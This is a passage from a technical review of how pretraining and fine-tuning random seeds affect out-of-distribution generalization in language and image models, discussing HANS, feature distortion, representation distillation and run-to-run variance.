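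If pretraining gives models better preferences, they should also lose less accuracy when the data change. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, RoBERTa and similar models with older ones on seven data sets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. In one test, they trained the models on long film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested them on short ones by critics. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network, fell from 89.9% to 63.7%, while BERT's fell from 91.8% to 87.6% and RoBERTa's from 94.3% to 91.0%. The amount of pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the older networks used word representations learned from about 840 billion words, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT.

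Pretrained models still performed worse on some kinds of new data. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on news headlines to rate how similar two sentences are, gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.91 with the correct scores on headlines but only 0.76 on another set of news sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues report one score per model and test, without repeating runs under different seeds, so their comparison does not measure the spread between runs.

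Their tests also do not identify the rule a model learned. BERT, trained on MNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters. The overlap heuristic probably works about equally well on both, so the similar scores do not show whether BERT relied on it.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, used tests that do distinguish between the rules. Besides HANS, they used PAWS, in which a model must judge whether two questions with the same words in a different order have the same meaning. They fine-tuned each model with five seeds, for up to 20 passes over the data. The table gives mean accuracies, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

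| Model (standard size) | MNLI | HANS, both halves | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% (0.5) | 49.9% (0.2) | 40.6% (1.9) |
| BERT | 84.5% (0.1) | 62.5% (3.4) | 36.1% (0.8) |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% (0.2) | 74.1% (0.9) | 42.6% (1.9) |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS well above the 50% that a model following the word-overlap heuristic would get, but made little difference on PAWS. If pretraining gave models a general preference for grammar over word overlap, it should have helped on both.

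Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the few fine-tuning examples that contradict the heuristic. They counted 727 MNLI pairs with complete word overlap and no entailment, about 0.2% of the training set. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted only 261 contradicting pairs, presumably because they matched the words differently.) To test this explanation, Tu and colleagues ranked all non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed progressively more of them, starting with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

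The scores on the separate parts of HANS fit this explanation. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic specifically, and BERT averaged 75.8% on that part of HANS, compared with 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, so models probably need more than the roughly 250 contradicting examples in the training data to learn from them. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each test quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

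On this account, pretraining mainly reduces the number of contradicting examples a model needs. Warstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they added contradicting sentences. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. That is too strong as a general rule, because some models in the other two experiments chose the right feature with no contradicting examples. But those experiments used simple grammatical features, while sentence inference also requires knowledge of meaning and of the world. Warstadt and colleagues expect that models need more pretraining to prefer such complex features.

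The spread across Tu and colleagues' five seeds directly tests whether runs share the preference, and BERT's runs do not fully share it. Their paper gives the standard deviation for BERT's 62.5% as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger figure is more plausible, since the standard deviation was 4.9 points on the lexical overlap part and 4.8 on the constituent part. These scores also average the half of the test where the heuristic works with the half where it fails. If scores hardly varied where the heuristic works, as in McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs, the 4.9 points on lexical overlap mean almost 10 points where it fails, not far below the 12 points McCoy and colleagues found. The runs still differed after longer fine-tuning had raised the average a good deal. RoBERTa's standard deviation on the lexical overlap part was only 2.0 points, although five runs give a rough estimate.

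Seeds may matter most when a model has almost enough evidence to switch from the heuristic to the right rule. A model with a strong preference for the right rule learns it without contradicting examples, and one with a strong preference for the wrong rule keeps it despite a few. Between these cases, a small difference in the output layer or the order of the data could decide whether a run switches. Warstadt and colleagues' results place the released RoBERTa about midway through this transition with no contradicting sentences added. BERT on MNLI may be in a similar position. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but it would allow pretraining to determine the average preference while the fine-tuning seed still affected individual runs.

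### How a new output layer can distort pretrained features

Even if pretraining supplies good features, fine-tuning can damage them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes this damage to the random starting weights of the new output layer. The first updates partly compensate for the poor output layer by changing the pretrained layers below it. These changes suit the training examples but can leave the output layer poorly matched to the network's representations of other inputs.

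Their mathematical model has a pretrained layer B and an output layer v, and its output for an input x is vᵀBx. For one example with correct answer y, a training step changes B in proportion to

(y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ

This change has no effect on inputs at right angles to x. Training therefore alters the features in the directions that the training data cover and leaves them unchanged in other directions, but the same output layer has to work with both.

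For example, suppose a network outputs v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Suppose also that pretraining has found the ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the output layer only has to learn v = 1. The only training example is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with the answer 1. If v starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training example exactly. But b₂ is still 1, because x₂ was always 0 in training, so for the new input x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 the network gives about 0.79 instead of 1.

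Linear probing avoids this by freezing the pretrained layers and training only the output layer. In the example, it finds v = 1 and gets both inputs right. But it cannot improve features that do not quite suit the task. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first, to find a good output layer, and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. They compared the three methods on image classification, with ten tests on unfamiliar images.

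| Method | Mean in-distribution accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD tests. The two exceptions used images collected to resemble the training set closely. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap, even when the researchers used the OOD test itself to choose the stopping point. The direct measurements of distortion are less striking. On one data set, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar and unfamiliar images by similar amounts, 0.0188 and 0.0167 on average. After linear probing, fine-tuning moved both by only about 0.001.

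The theory explains low OOD accuracy better than it explains differences between seeds. Distortion occurs even when the output layer starts at exactly zero, with no randomness. In the calculation above, starting v at 0.5 instead of 0 changes the wrong answer only from 0.79 to 0.83, and real output layers usually start much closer to zero. Distortion could therefore make every run worse in much the same way.

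The measured spreads are suggestive but come from only three runs per method. On satellite photographs, with training images from North America and test images from Africa and Europe, fine-tuning scored 32.0% ± 3.5 points (90% confidence interval), and probing first scored 36.8% ± 1.3. When models trained on sketches were tested on other kinds of picture, the interval shrank from ±2.2 points with fine-tuning to ±0.9 with probing first, but on another data set it grew from ±0.2 to ±0.9. Probing first should remove one source of variation, because the output layer starts from nearly the same place in every run, but the data order still varies.

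Kumar and colleagues tested only image models, and their remedy may not carry over to HANS. Their theory assumes that, once the pretrained features are fixed, the training data determine the right output layer. But BERT represents both word overlap and grammatical roles, and MNLI barely distinguishes a rule based on one from a rule based on the other, so a linear probe could also learn either rule.

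### Ambiguous data and newer language models

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. There is no fine-tuning seed in this case, so any preference they show between two rules must come from earlier training or from the prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) examined this with OpenAI's GPT-3. When the examples could be sorted by either sentiment or topic, GPT-3 tended to treat the labels as standing for sentiment. The same kind of bias seems to affect reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' test to models trained by reward and found that they too favor features that are easier to extract.

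More recently, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argued that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. But the fine-tuning method can also affect the outcome. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three Llama models on data with misleading correlations. On one instruction-following task with a 90% rate of such correlations, mean accuracy was 32.9% after training on model answers and 39.9% after training on answers marked as good or bad. Part of that gap may reflect how well each method suits the task in general.

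Developers may also be able to state the intended rule instead of relying on the model to prefer it. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses AmbiMath, a set of training examples that fit several rules, and adds a plain-language description of the task as a training signal. The description helps select the intended rule when the examples alone cannot. This still depends on pretraining, because the model has to understand the description, but developers no longer have to find examples that contradict every wrong rule.

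## The view that the chance lies in the pretraining run

McCoy and colleagues started all 100 runs from the same released weights, so they couldn't show how much those weights depended on chance. A third view is that most of the chance variation arises in pretraining. Pretraining runs that look equally good can produce quite different representations, and on this view the representation largely determines how well the network generalizes after fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park make the most direct case for this view, using 278 small networks they pretrained on artificial data.

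### An artificial world of cities

The data describe a world that Park (2026) introduced in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. It has 5,175 cities on a flat map, 5,075 of them real and 100 invented. Each city's name is a random number, which gives no clue to its location. The network reads statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities, and learns to predict each next character. There are seven kinds of geometric statement, and none of them gives a city's coordinates. The network has to infer from thousands of distances and angles where the cities lie in relation to each other. (Half of the examples also use temporary places, whose coordinates do appear in the text.)

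In fine-tuning, the network learns the new task of predicting the signed angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world. The four cities in each fine-tuning example come from the same group, while the OOD test combines cities from both. An answer is correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. Guessing at random would score 6%, and always giving the most common angle would score 10%.

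The fine-tuning data leave the outcome open because within-group examples cannot reveal whether the two groups of cities are aligned. Suppose a network's internal map of the Americas is turned 90 degrees relative to its map of everywhere else. It would still get the angle between Lima–Toronto and Boston–Bogotá right, because both lines turn together, but its answer for Lima–Toronto and Paris–Cairo would be 90 degrees off. Most MNLI pairs similarly cannot reveal the overlap heuristic. But the pretraining statements mix the two groups freely, so every run had enough information to place all the cities on one map.

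### 278 pretraining runs

Yang and Park fine-tuned 278 networks with the same fine-tuning seed. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%, and three of those reached 40%. Another 47 scored between 20.5% and 30%. The remaining 216, more than three quarters, scored 20.5% or lower. Yang and Park set that threshold just above the best score of networks whose pretraining text never related the two groups.

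Runs with a lower pretraining loss did somewhat better, but the correlation between loss and OOD accuracy (−0.41) is too weak to identify the good runs. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of the best 15, while 27 runs picked at random would include one or two. In-distribution accuracy is not much more useful. The median run scored 89% on new within-group questions, but most runs with about that score failed across groups.

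Small differences in loss might still have mattered, so Yang and Park also compared the runs at the same loss. They fine-tuned 266 of them from the point in pretraining where each first reached a loss of about 0.960. OOD accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. These scores correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the finished networks, so the later part of pretraining largely preserved the order of the runs. This fits Park's finding that, in the same kind of network, the internal map took shape in roughly the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, although accuracy continued to rise.

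The scores range from 7% to 50%, but each is the highest OOD accuracy that a run reached at any point in fine-tuning. A developer without an OOD test wouldn't know when to stop, so some runs would end with lower accuracy than their scores. When Yang and Park followed four runs to the end of ordinary fine-tuning, all four finished between 10% and 23%, including one whose score was among the three highest of the 278.

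Yang and Park also found no reliable way to identify the good runs before fine-tuning. They tried several summaries of the internal map, including how well the two groups of cities fit into one coordinate system. None correlated with OOD accuracy more strongly than 0.16 in either direction, so the turned map in the example above is not a good description of what usually goes wrong. The best predictor was a linear probe that read the answer to the new task from the frozen network's activations. The 27 runs with the highest probe scores included only seven of the best 15, though this was well above chance.

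### Comparing the two seeds

To compare the seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with fourteen seeds each. The table gives the OOD accuracy of each network, labelled by its score among the original 278.

| Original score | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| 30–40% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| 20.5–30% | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
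| 20.5–30% | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| 20.5–30% | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| 20.5% or less | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| 20.5% or less | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance in these scores. The fine-tuning seed has a large effect on only three networks, all borderline cases. One of these usually scored around 13% and was probably in the middle group only because of a lucky fine-tuning seed.

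However, Yang and Park chose the seven networks to cover the whole range, which raises the pretraining seed's share. Two of the seven came from the top 15 runs, which make up only 5% of the total, and one would expect five or six of a random seven to come from the bottom group. Yang and Park therefore repeated the comparison with 43 networks picked at random and ten fine-tuning seeds each, and the pretraining seed's share fell to 73.6%. This is the better estimate for a typical set of runs, and the pretraining seed still has most of the influence. Both effects were small in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points between pretrained networks and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds, because most of the networks scored close to the floor.

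The comparison also leaves out a source of randomness in ordinary fine-tuning. The new task uses the same output layer as pretraining, whereas a BERT classifier starts with a random output layer, which could increase the fine-tuning seed's share of the variation.

### Initial weights and data order

A pretraining run could be good because of its initial weights or its data order. Yang and Park took ten seeds and paired each one's initial weights with every other one's data order, which required 90 further pretraining runs. The initial weights of good runs did not do well with most other data orders, which counts against the weights being the cause. A seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under the other data orders, and of 0.02 with the average score of its data order under the other initial weights. The best of the ten seeds had originally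 scored about 41%, but its initial weights averaged 15% with other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with other initial weights.

Some new combinations beat both of their sources. The best scored 36%, while its two source seeds had scored 30% and 25%. Of the 90 combinations, 14 (16%) scored above 20.5%, compared with 22% of the 278 original runs. Three of the ten seeds were among the best 15 runs, yet recombining the ten worked no better than drawing new seeds.

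The likely reason is that training is unstable at the start. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) showed that even an extremely small change to a network early in training reliably makes an otherwise identical run diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. A good result would then depend on how particular weights respond to particular early examples, and changing either the weights or the examples would lose it. But Yang and Park trained each combination only once. If training is that sensitive, repeating a run with the same two seeds and a tiny numerical difference might also change the score. The grid shows that neither component predicts a good run by itself, but it can't distinguish an interaction between them from this noise.

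### Changing the representation directly

The evidence so far shows that pretraining runs differ, but not that their representations cause the difference. Yang and Park tested whether they do by changing the representations.

They first gave networks the true map by adding a signal computed from each city's real coordinates at every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Mean OOD accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. It stayed at 17% when they gave each city another city's coordinates, so the gain came from the correct geometry. This shows that a good enough representation is sufficient, but not that the lucky runs had anything like it, since the best of the 278 scored only 50% and a network that receives the coordinates can easily calculate the angle.

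The second test is closer to the question, because it uses representations that networks learned themselves. In distillation, one network, the recipient, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Yang and Park used one of the best runs as the teacher and poor runs as recipients. They continued each recipient's pretraining on ordinary text with an added penalty,

L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the activations after the fifth of the network's six layers, x is the text, and θ and θ_teacher are the weights of the two networks. The penalty is zero when both networks represent the text identically. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with the penalty still in place. For comparison, they trained other copies to match the teacher's behavior, meaning its probabilities for the next character. The third recipient in the table was pretrained on text that never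 related the Americas to the rest of the world.

| Training before and during fine-tuning | Poor run A | Poor run B | Run with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Distilling the teacher's behavior | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Distilling the teacher's representation | 28.0% | 27.1% | 32.0% |

Distilling behavior brought the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's but did not improve OOD accuracy. Giving this training five times the weight raised OOD accuracy in the two poor runs only to about 11% and 10%. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same predictions on the pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn next. The last column is the most surprising because Yang and Park also tried to repair such networks by training them on the missing statements about both groups, and none of 25 attempts exceeded 20.5%.

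The gain depends on keeping the penalty during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park removed it after the first stage, one poor run peaked at 20% and fell back to 13%, and the other reached only 10%. Evidently, a good representation helps only if it survives fine-tuning. Of the 278 runs, those whose weights changed most during ordinary fine-tuning tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues had blamed such distortion on the random output layer, but here it happens without one.

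Yang and Park therefore fine-tuned all the runs again, penalizing each network for moving away from its recent representation. Many poor runs could then no longer learn even the within-group task. In-distribution accuracy, which had been high in almost all runs, now ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with OOD accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. A developer could use in-distribution accuracy under this penalty to test candidates without OOD data, although every candidate would have to be fine-tuned.

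The runs that did best in the original comparison did not reliably have the most useful representations to copy, which complicates the idea of a lucky run. When Yang and Park distilled 274 teachers into one poor run, the recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's score under the penalty. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, it correlated at −0.21 with the teacher's score under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning scores also reflect how much fine-tuning damages the representation. If so, pretraining determines what a network could achieve, and the fine-tuning method helps determine whether it does. Yang and Park don't know which property of the representation matters, and distillation leaves the recipients far below the 90% that networks reached with the true coordinates.

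### Two small language models

Yang and Park repeated the distillation test on Pythia, a family of publicly available language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) pretrained the smaller versions nine more times each, so there are ten runs per size that differ only in their pretraining seed. Yang and Park used the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights.

They taught the models facts about invented people, such as which city someone lives in and which country that city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, the training text also included the question that combines the two facts, "in which country does X live?", and its answer. The OOD test consists of this question for the other 160. Guessing would score 5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten smaller models scored between 21% and 32%, and the ten larger ones between 30% and 54%.

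Yang and Park then distilled strong runs into weak ones. As a control, they used the weak run's own original representation as the target, to check that the benefit didn't come simply from keeping the representation fixed. The table gives means over four fine-tuning seeds, with ranges where they tried several settings.

| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Own representation as target | Strong run's representation as target |
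|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, weakest run (layer 10 of 12) | 22.2% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| 410M, first weak run (layers 20 and 22 of 24) | 27.8% | 34–42% | 47–56% |
| 410M, second weak run (layers 20 and 22 of 24) | 37.0% | 31–37% | 48–55% |

The improvement is large, and at 160M every distilled model beat every control, but it appears only in the deeper layers. At layer 2 of the smaller model, a strong run's representation gave no improvement over the control. A first attempt on the larger model, at layers 8 and 12 with a heavier penalty, didn't beat the control in any setting, so Yang and Park tried the deeper layers. They report each run's best OOD accuracy during fine-tuning, which raises all the figures somewhat.

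The choice of teachers raises the same difficulty as in the city world. Yang and Park picked the 410M teachers by their scores under the penalty. One teacher had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, the same as the weakest run, which it then helped to improve. The experiment is good evidence that useful representations differ between pretraining runs and can move from one to another, but weaker evidence that they explain which runs do well after ordinary fine-tuning.

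The Pythia models also suggest that a developer might notice some unlucky pretraining runs, unlike those in the city world. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent across pretraining seeds, but two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, and in both the loss had suddenly spiked during pretraining. No comparable set of repeated runs has tested Yang and Park's claim on a model close to the size of today's leading systems.

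### Equal loss without a change of seed

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, that pretraining loss is an incomplete guide to what a model can learn later. They used artificial text generated by random processes whose true probabilities they knew. A model reaches the lowest possible loss on such text by predicting the true probabilities, and many different settings of the weights do this. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could predict hidden features of a sentence from each model's representation of it.

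| How they produced the representation | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Pretraining designed to harm later learning | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| A table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities predicts the text perfectly but is the worst starting point for both tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with nearly the same pretraining loss, and continuing to pretrain after the loss levelled off improved accuracy on later tasks.

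Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness, or how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, Tr(∇²L), which adds up the curvature of the loss L over all the weights, so a smaller value means a flatter minimum. Even a perfect model is often surprised by the next word, so each batch of text keeps nudging the weights after the loss has stopped falling. In their theory, which assumes very small steps, these nudges gradually move the weights θ along the set of equally good solutions toward flatter ones:

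dθ/dt = −¼ ∇Tr(∇²L(θ))

The gradient here covers only directions that keep the loss at its minimum. In the experiments, flatter models transferred better. The harmful pretraining gave a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for ordinary pretraining. But the theory is about plain gradient descent, and the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate method.

This supports one part of Yang and Park's argument, that models with equal loss can have unequal representations. It provides little evidence about chance, because Liu and colleagues varied the training method, model size and training length, and didn't compare seeds. Their tests were also mainly in-distribution. A steady drift toward flatter solutions would affect every run, so it might even make runs more alike.

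More recent work has found similar effects in larger models, again by changing the training method. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For a model with a billion weights, a setting of 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, changed the optimizer so that the solutions for different parts of the pretraining text lay closer together. With nearly the same pretraining loss, their model of 3 billion weights did up to 15% better on mathematics problems. Choosing a better pretraining method may therefore improve the odds for every seed as well, though neither experiment measured the spread between seeds.

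Flatness may also affect how much general ability a model retains after fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), flatter fine-tuned models tended to retain more, while sharper ones scored higher on the fine-tuning task. The clearest comparison covered only eight models.

### When the same pretrained weights give different results

If pretraining settles most of the outcome, one good set of pretrained weights should generalize well under nearly any fine-tuning seed. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports two exceptions. The researchers fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, to judge whether two shapes in a picture are the same, keeping the initial pretrained weights fixed and changing only the order of the training examples. In the two setups that generalized best, one of the five seeds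 in one setup and two of the five in the other did much worse on all three OOD tests than the remaining seeds, which did well.

In Yang and Park's experiment, only borderline networks were this sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. But the CLIP models were the best in their study, so such sensitivity doesn't always mean that a model has a mediocre representation. BERT's 100 runs may have differed so much on subject-object swaps because the pretraining run that Google released happened to be borderline for that construction. Or fine-tuning on MNLI may leave more to chance than fine-tuning on angles does, because a sentence model can easily rely on word overlap instead. Runs from one set of weights cannot distinguish between these explanations.

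## The view that much of the variation between runs is noise

A fourth view is that when two runs score differently, the seed often hasn't produced models that differ in any important way, although the first three views all assume it has. Two equally good models can score differently on a finite test by luck, and a run can score badly because its training failed rather than because it learned a different rule. Researchers would have to rule out both possibilities before asking what a seed changed.

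### Lucky seeds and finite tests

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, distinguishes test-set variance from distribution-wise variance. Test-set variance is the variance between runs in accuracy on one particular test. Distribution-wise variance is the variance between runs in the accuracy the models would have on unlimited new questions of the same kind. Only distribution-wise variance reflects a difference in how good the models are.

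To compare them, he trained a small image classifier from scratch 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so seeds that did well on one set of photographs were hardly better than others on a new set.

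The distribution-wise variance can be estimated from a single test if there are enough runs. Suppose a share pᵢ of the runs answer question i correctly. If errors on different questions were independent, the variance of the test score would be the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all n questions, divided by n². Any variance beyond that comes from questions that runs tend to get right or wrong together. Jordan proves that this excess, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the distribution-wise variance:

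V = n/(n − 1) × [Var(test accuracy) − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

If the image classifiers' errors were independent, the SD would be 0.145 points, and the observed SD was 0.149. The estimated distribution-wise SD is only 0.033 points. This holds only with enough training, since the distribution-wise SD was 0.52 points after 4 passes over the data instead of 64.

Jordan also fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task in which the model judges whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing. There were 3,668 sentence pairs for training and 1,725 for testing.

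| Model | SD on the test set (points) | Estimated distribution-wise SD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard size | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, larger size | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The finite size of the test set accounts for about 93% of the variance between the standard-size runs, but only about 14% of the variance between the larger ones. Training the standard-size model many times and keeping the best run would therefore gain almost nothing. The 15% of its runs that scored highest on the validation set beat the average run by only 0.09 points on the test set. For the larger model, keeping the best run does find better models.

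Runs with similar accuracy can still give different answers to many individual questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy had an SD of only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the average, as one would expect if the runs were equally good. They can still matter to someone who depends on a single answer, such as a patient awaiting a diagnosis.

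The paper's more striking example is probably a mistake. It reports that two runs on MRPC, where accuracy averaged 90.3%, were both right on only 52.33% of the items. But two runs that are each 90% accurate must both be right on at least about 80% of the items.

### Runs that fail to train

The larger BERT's runs differ in quality, but not necessarily because they learned different rules. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned this model 2,100 times on four tasks. On the three smaller data sets, some runs scored close to what always choosing the most common label would score. On MRPC and on RTE, a small sentence-inference data set, the scores formed two clusters, and one cluster was made up of these failed runs.

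The starting values of the output layer and the order of the data contributed about equally to the spread, and varying either one alone produced nearly all of it. On MRPC, the SD was 6.1 points across all runs and 5.8 or 5.9 with one of the two seeds held fixed. If each seed had independently contributed half of the variance, fixing one would have reduced the SD to about 4.3.

Jordan found the same in his image classifiers, even when he changed only a single starting weight, multiplying it by 1.001. After 128 passes over the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test photographs, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. It may therefore make little sense to ask which part of the seed caused a particular result.

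Some seeds nevertheless did better than others in Dodge and colleagues' experiment. One set of starting values for the output layer was among the best three on all four tasks, which would rarely happen by chance. Their statistical test is less convincing, because it compares the seeds that ranked best and worst, which would differ somewhat even if all seeds were equally good. The worst seeds on MRPC and RTE also had more failed runs, so a good seed may simply be one from which training rarely fails. Luck in the evaluation probably also raised the best scores. Their best RTE run scored 77.3%, compared with 70.4% in earlier work, but they picked it from 625 runs using only 277 validation pairs.

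*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) investigates why these runs fail. It counts a run as failed if its final accuracy is no higher than that of always predicting the most common label. In the failed RTE runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each of two labels a probability of 50%. The gradients, which determine how much each weight changes, had almost vanished in the lower layers, so training mostly changed the top of the network. The failed models had not even learned to fit the training data, so their failure can't be explained by their learning a shallow rule in place of a better one.

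Many researchers had blamed small data sets for failed runs. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues cut three data sets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned the larger BERT 25 times on each. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data set, only one of the 75 runs failed. The failures were therefore caused by too few training steps rather than too few examples.

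The other cause was a detail of the optimizer, Adam, which sets the size of each training step. The usual BERT recipe left out a correction that multiplies the step size at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This factor is about 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. Without it, the early steps are several times too large. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction, kept the learning rate small and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares 25 runs of the larger BERT under each recipe. Each task has its own performance measure, shown here with a maximum of 100.

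| Task | Mean, usual recipe | Mean, new recipe | SD, usual recipe | SD, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 67.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 45.6 | 62.1 | 25.6 | 1.8 |

The SD for RTE under the usual recipe makes training look more stable than it was. Always predicting the most common label would score 53%, so a mean of 50.9% implies that most runs failed. Failed runs all score about the same, which lowers the SD.

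Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to differences in generalization, because runs with almost the same training loss had different accuracy on held-out data. But the RTE held-out set has only 278 sentence pairs. For tasks with two labels, Jordan derives a simple formula, e/2n, for the variance in accuracy that the test set's finite size alone should produce, where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. It assumes, for example, that pairs labeled "entailment" by 30% of runs are entailments 30% of the time. With an error rate of 32.7% and 278 pairs, the formula gives an SD of 2.4 points, most of the observed 2.7. That assumption may not hold for these runs, but the remaining spread on RTE is only weak evidence that they generalized differently.

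Failed runs may still distort recent measurements. Zhou, Savova and Wang used RTE twice, because two collections of tasks include it. Mean accuracy was 84.0% in one case and 69.6% in the other, where the SD was 18.2 points. Three runs near 84% and two failed runs near 48% would give about that mean and SD.

A larger and more recent model shows a milder version of the problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained an Alibaba model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek by training a small set of added weights. They repeated one training recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than every improvement they had attributed to better data or a better recipe.

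They conclude that training variance is roughly twice as large as sampling error, apparently by comparing the 7.7-point range with a margin of error of ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the sampling SD is about 1.7 points, and the SD between runs, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. But three runs are too few to establish the ratio. Their own 95% interval for the SD between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the ratio could be from about 1.3 to 16.

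The spread also comes almost entirely from one run, which left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. It scored 35.6% on the logic questions, about 20 points below the other two. The model still answered most questions correctly, so this was not the kind of failure Mosbach and colleagues describe. The limited number of test questions cannot explain the low score either, so treating all seed variation as noise would miss a real fault in that run.

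### Test data of a different kind

Jordan's main result applies when the test data come from the same source as the training data, and he found that it does not hold otherwise. He trained 1,000 image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The distribution-wise SD was 0.034 points on the standard validation set and 0.071 on a second set that other researchers had collected to match it. On three sets designed to differ from the standard one, the SD ranged from 0.179 to 0.257 and was highest on a set of sketches.

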